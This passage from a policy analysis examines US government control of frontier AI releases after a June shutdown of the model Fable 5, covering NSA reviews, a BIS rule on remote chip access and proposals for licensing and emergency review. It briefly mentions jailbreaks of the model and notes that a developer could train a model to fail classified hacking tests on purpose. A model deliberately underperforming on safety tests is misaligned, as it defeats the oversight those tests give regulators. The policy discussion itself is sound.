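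Involving several offices could make this worse. In June one part of the government reportedly approved Fable 5 while another found it alarming, and that could happen again if no single agency is in charge of the review. Trump's order does make the NSA's director responsible for deciding whether a model counts as "covered", but it makes nobody responsible for deciding whether a model is ready for release, because formally that isn't the government's decision.

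Another gap is that the framework covers hosted models but not open ones, which are riskier because companies can't withdraw weights once they are published. The exclusion has a practical excuse, since the best open models come from Chinese companies that would not submit them to the NSA. But it would also let an American developer avoid the review by releasing an open model.

The White House has a good reason to classify the hacking tests, as the order requires. If officials published the exact tests, a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a foreign government could learn what American agencies fear most. This does not justify hiding the procedure, such as who decides, how long the review may take and how a company can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such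 an important technology, as Forlini reported.

Critics also warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Smaller firms without an invitation would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Many of them make less advanced models, which the review would not cover, so the immediate harm to them as developers is probably small.

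The choice of trusted partners may matter more. A security start-up without early access to a new model could spend weeks competing against rivals that have it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing partners. It also objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes.

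### Whether Commerce has used the power again

No second letter has been reported, but that is only weak evidence that Commerce has not sent one. The department does not publish these letters, and a company might prefer to comply quietly. A shutdown like the one in June would be nearly impossible to hide, but a letter that arrived before a model's launch would be much easier to keep secret because customers would not know that a model was missing.

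For the same reason, outsiders can learn how the government handled later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, only if the companies or officials choose to tell them. Under its 30 June commitments, Anthropic would have had to offer chosen government partners early access to Fable 5.2 if the model materially advanced abilities that matter to national security. That commitment does not require Anthropic to publish the partners' conclusions.

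Months after Lutnick lifted the June controls, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

In November BIS published a rule on remote access, the central issue in the legal dispute over Fable 5. The rule covers access to computing power but does not restrict ordinary use of an AI model.

The rule closes a gap in the chip controls, which limited American companies' shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers customers whose parent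 company is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement applies above a set amount of computing power, counted across linked data centres so that an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings.

The rule's licence requirement applies when a company moves chips or changes how it uses chips already abroad, not when somebody asks a model a question. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS's stated aim, which is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models. A Canadian developer who uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API is doing something different. BIS's press release (2026) likewise describes the rule's subject as remote access to "chips and servers".

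The rule is much narrower than a ban on every foreign person using a named model, but it could still affect AI companies that run models in foreign data centres, because their chip suppliers will ask who the customers are. It may also be hard to apply if a Chinese firm uses a hosted model so heavily that the data centre is in effect providing it with large amounts of computing power.

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's older position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule does this by controlling the chips according to their eventual use, so BIS did not have to adopt Lutnick's apparent theory that using hosted software is itself an export.

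The rule also formally removed the Biden-era control on model weights. Commerce had stopped enforcing that control in May 2025, but its category, 4E091, remained in the regulations until November. Officials who wanted to control weights in June therefore still had a category for them, although reviving it would have been awkward because the administration had condemned the rule that created it. The government ended up with fewer published controls on models than it had at the time of the June order, but its power to control them by private letter did not change.

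BIS issued this as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson reports that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping that step. Everyone can still read the rule, data centres already serving the affected customers have 90 days to get a licence, and companies can send objections until 19 January 2027. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The comparison is a little unfair to Lutnick, because nobody could write a 132-page rule in an afternoon. It works better as an argument against keeping the June approach for the next model, because Commerce has now had months to write down its standards.

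### A statutory power to block releases

Days before the government used export controls on his company's AI models, Amodei called for it to have more power over such models. In an essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he argued that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment shows its risks are unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein agrees that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

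A new law would fix the June order's most obvious defect, its doubtful legal basis. Rasser notes that Legion's lawsuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. An explicit power over AI models would be much easier to defend than a rule about foreign military intelligence.

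It is less clear that Amodei's version would have produced a better decision about Fable 5. The model had already been through outside assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute was still improving its jailbreak at launch. An official with the power to block the release would have had to decide whether an unfinished attack made the risk unacceptable. Delaying the release by a week or two so the institute could finish might well have been best for everyone. But a law would have to specify whether to release or delay a model when test results are uncertain.

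Amazon's report also came after the launch. The power would have to cover models already on sale to address such findings, and recalling a model harms customers more than delaying its release.

Congress would then have to define an outside assessor. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and sold its models, Anthropic had chosen Katie Moussouris to review the report, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so none of them was clearly independent. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, the proposal has the Defense Department choose the centres, and many already work under its contracts. That department was fighting Anthropic in court in June, so the company would have had reason to object.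 Naming a different sponsor would be an easy way to improve the proposal.

The Federation also wants NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to publish criteria for trusted partners. This suggestion fits the facts of that spring better than its other one. If Anthropic had known in advance which business ties to China would disqualify a Glasswing member, it could have avoided the quarrel over SK Telecom, or at least known it was taking a risk.

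A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Such a requirement would have addressed the officials' complaint that Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the voluntary process was ready. But it would not have helped them decide how to respond to a jailbreak on 12 June unless Congress had also given them suitable remedies.

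### A published threshold

Mayer Brown suggested a public entry in 0Y521 with technical thresholds, a smaller change that needs no new law. It would have given Anthropic warning and eased the suspicion of retaliation, since a threshold set at the level of Mythos would also apply to OpenAI as soon as its models crossed it. The government's classified benchmark makes publishing a threshold harder, though BIS could describe one in general terms without revealing the test questions.

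A threshold based on ability does not fit the complaint about Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a threshold based on what the underlying model can do would require a licence for both from the first day, however good Fable 5's safeguards were, or for neither. A useful threshold would have to take safeguards into account, and the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak would then become a dispute over whether Fable 5 still qualified.

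As models improve, a fixed threshold would also cover more of them every few months, so BIS would have to keep raising it or end up licensing the whole industry. A published control would have the same legal weakness as the letter when applied to ordinary users, because BIS would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser, who works at the technology policy organisation Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent agency to review AI security. The agency would examine frontier models for 30 days before release. If somebody reported a serious threat, it could also open a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order. It would have to publish written findings, and the remedy would depend on them. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

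| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate boost to misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

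On the public evidence, Amazon's finding belongs in the first row, so Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier. An official who believed Sacks's description would have chosen the third or fourth row. The scheme would therefore not have removed the disagreement, but it would have required someone to test the claim and record the result.

The timetable looks realistic. A 72-hour review that began when Amazon shared its report on Thursday evening would have ended on Sunday evening, 14 June. Rasser says reviewers would be checking one claim against tests they had already run, which takes far less time than a full evaluation. The UK institute's testers had needed about two days to extend their jailbreak to longer tasks, so three days might have been enough to learn whether Amazon's method also worked on hard tasks.

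If the flaw had been as bad as Sacks believed, leaving Fable 5 online for three days could have been dangerous, so Congress would probably have to allow a brief suspension during the review. Rasser also gives the agency 30 days to issue its full written determination. A temporary order could therefore have kept Fable 5 offline until about mid-July, longer than Lutnick did. The limits on severity and the prospect of a court hearing would make this less likely, but the deadline alone would not have shortened the June shutdown.

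The scheme also depends on funding. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, nearly three times what it has received in total since 2024. Without the specialists, officials conducting a 72-hour review would in effect be taking one company's word over another's.

Rasser convincingly answers the fear that companies would capture such an agency. In June a chief executive raised a concern about another company's product with a cabinet secretary, and officials settled the matter in private. An agency with fixed terms for its leaders and published findings would be harder to influence than that private process.

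### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing worry about the wider effects of a permanent system. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, because large companies could shape the rules until only a few models could be released. Its publisher, founded by Andrew Ng, discloses that he sits on Amazon's board. The publisher nevertheless accepts that if governments do intervene, they should use a predictable, open and fairly permissive process.

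The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford a team to deal with the NSA for a month and a company with 20 employees may not be able to. Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in 2025.

The events of June provide a better argument. The NSA was reportedly pressing for controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If the government had held a general power to refuse releases, officials who distrusted Anthropic could have kept the model from reaching the public, and there would have been no customers to complain. Lutnick came under pressure to settle partly because people knew what they had lost. A licensing office that slowly refused a release would attract much less attention.

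But the lack of a US licensing system for AI models did not protect Anthropic in June. Officials stopped the model with a power that Congress had written for other purposes, with few limits on its use and little scope for courts to review it. Rejecting a licensing law would leave that power in place. Opponents of licensing who want companies to be free to release their models would also have to persuade Congress to restrict "is informed" letters, which none of these proposals does directly.
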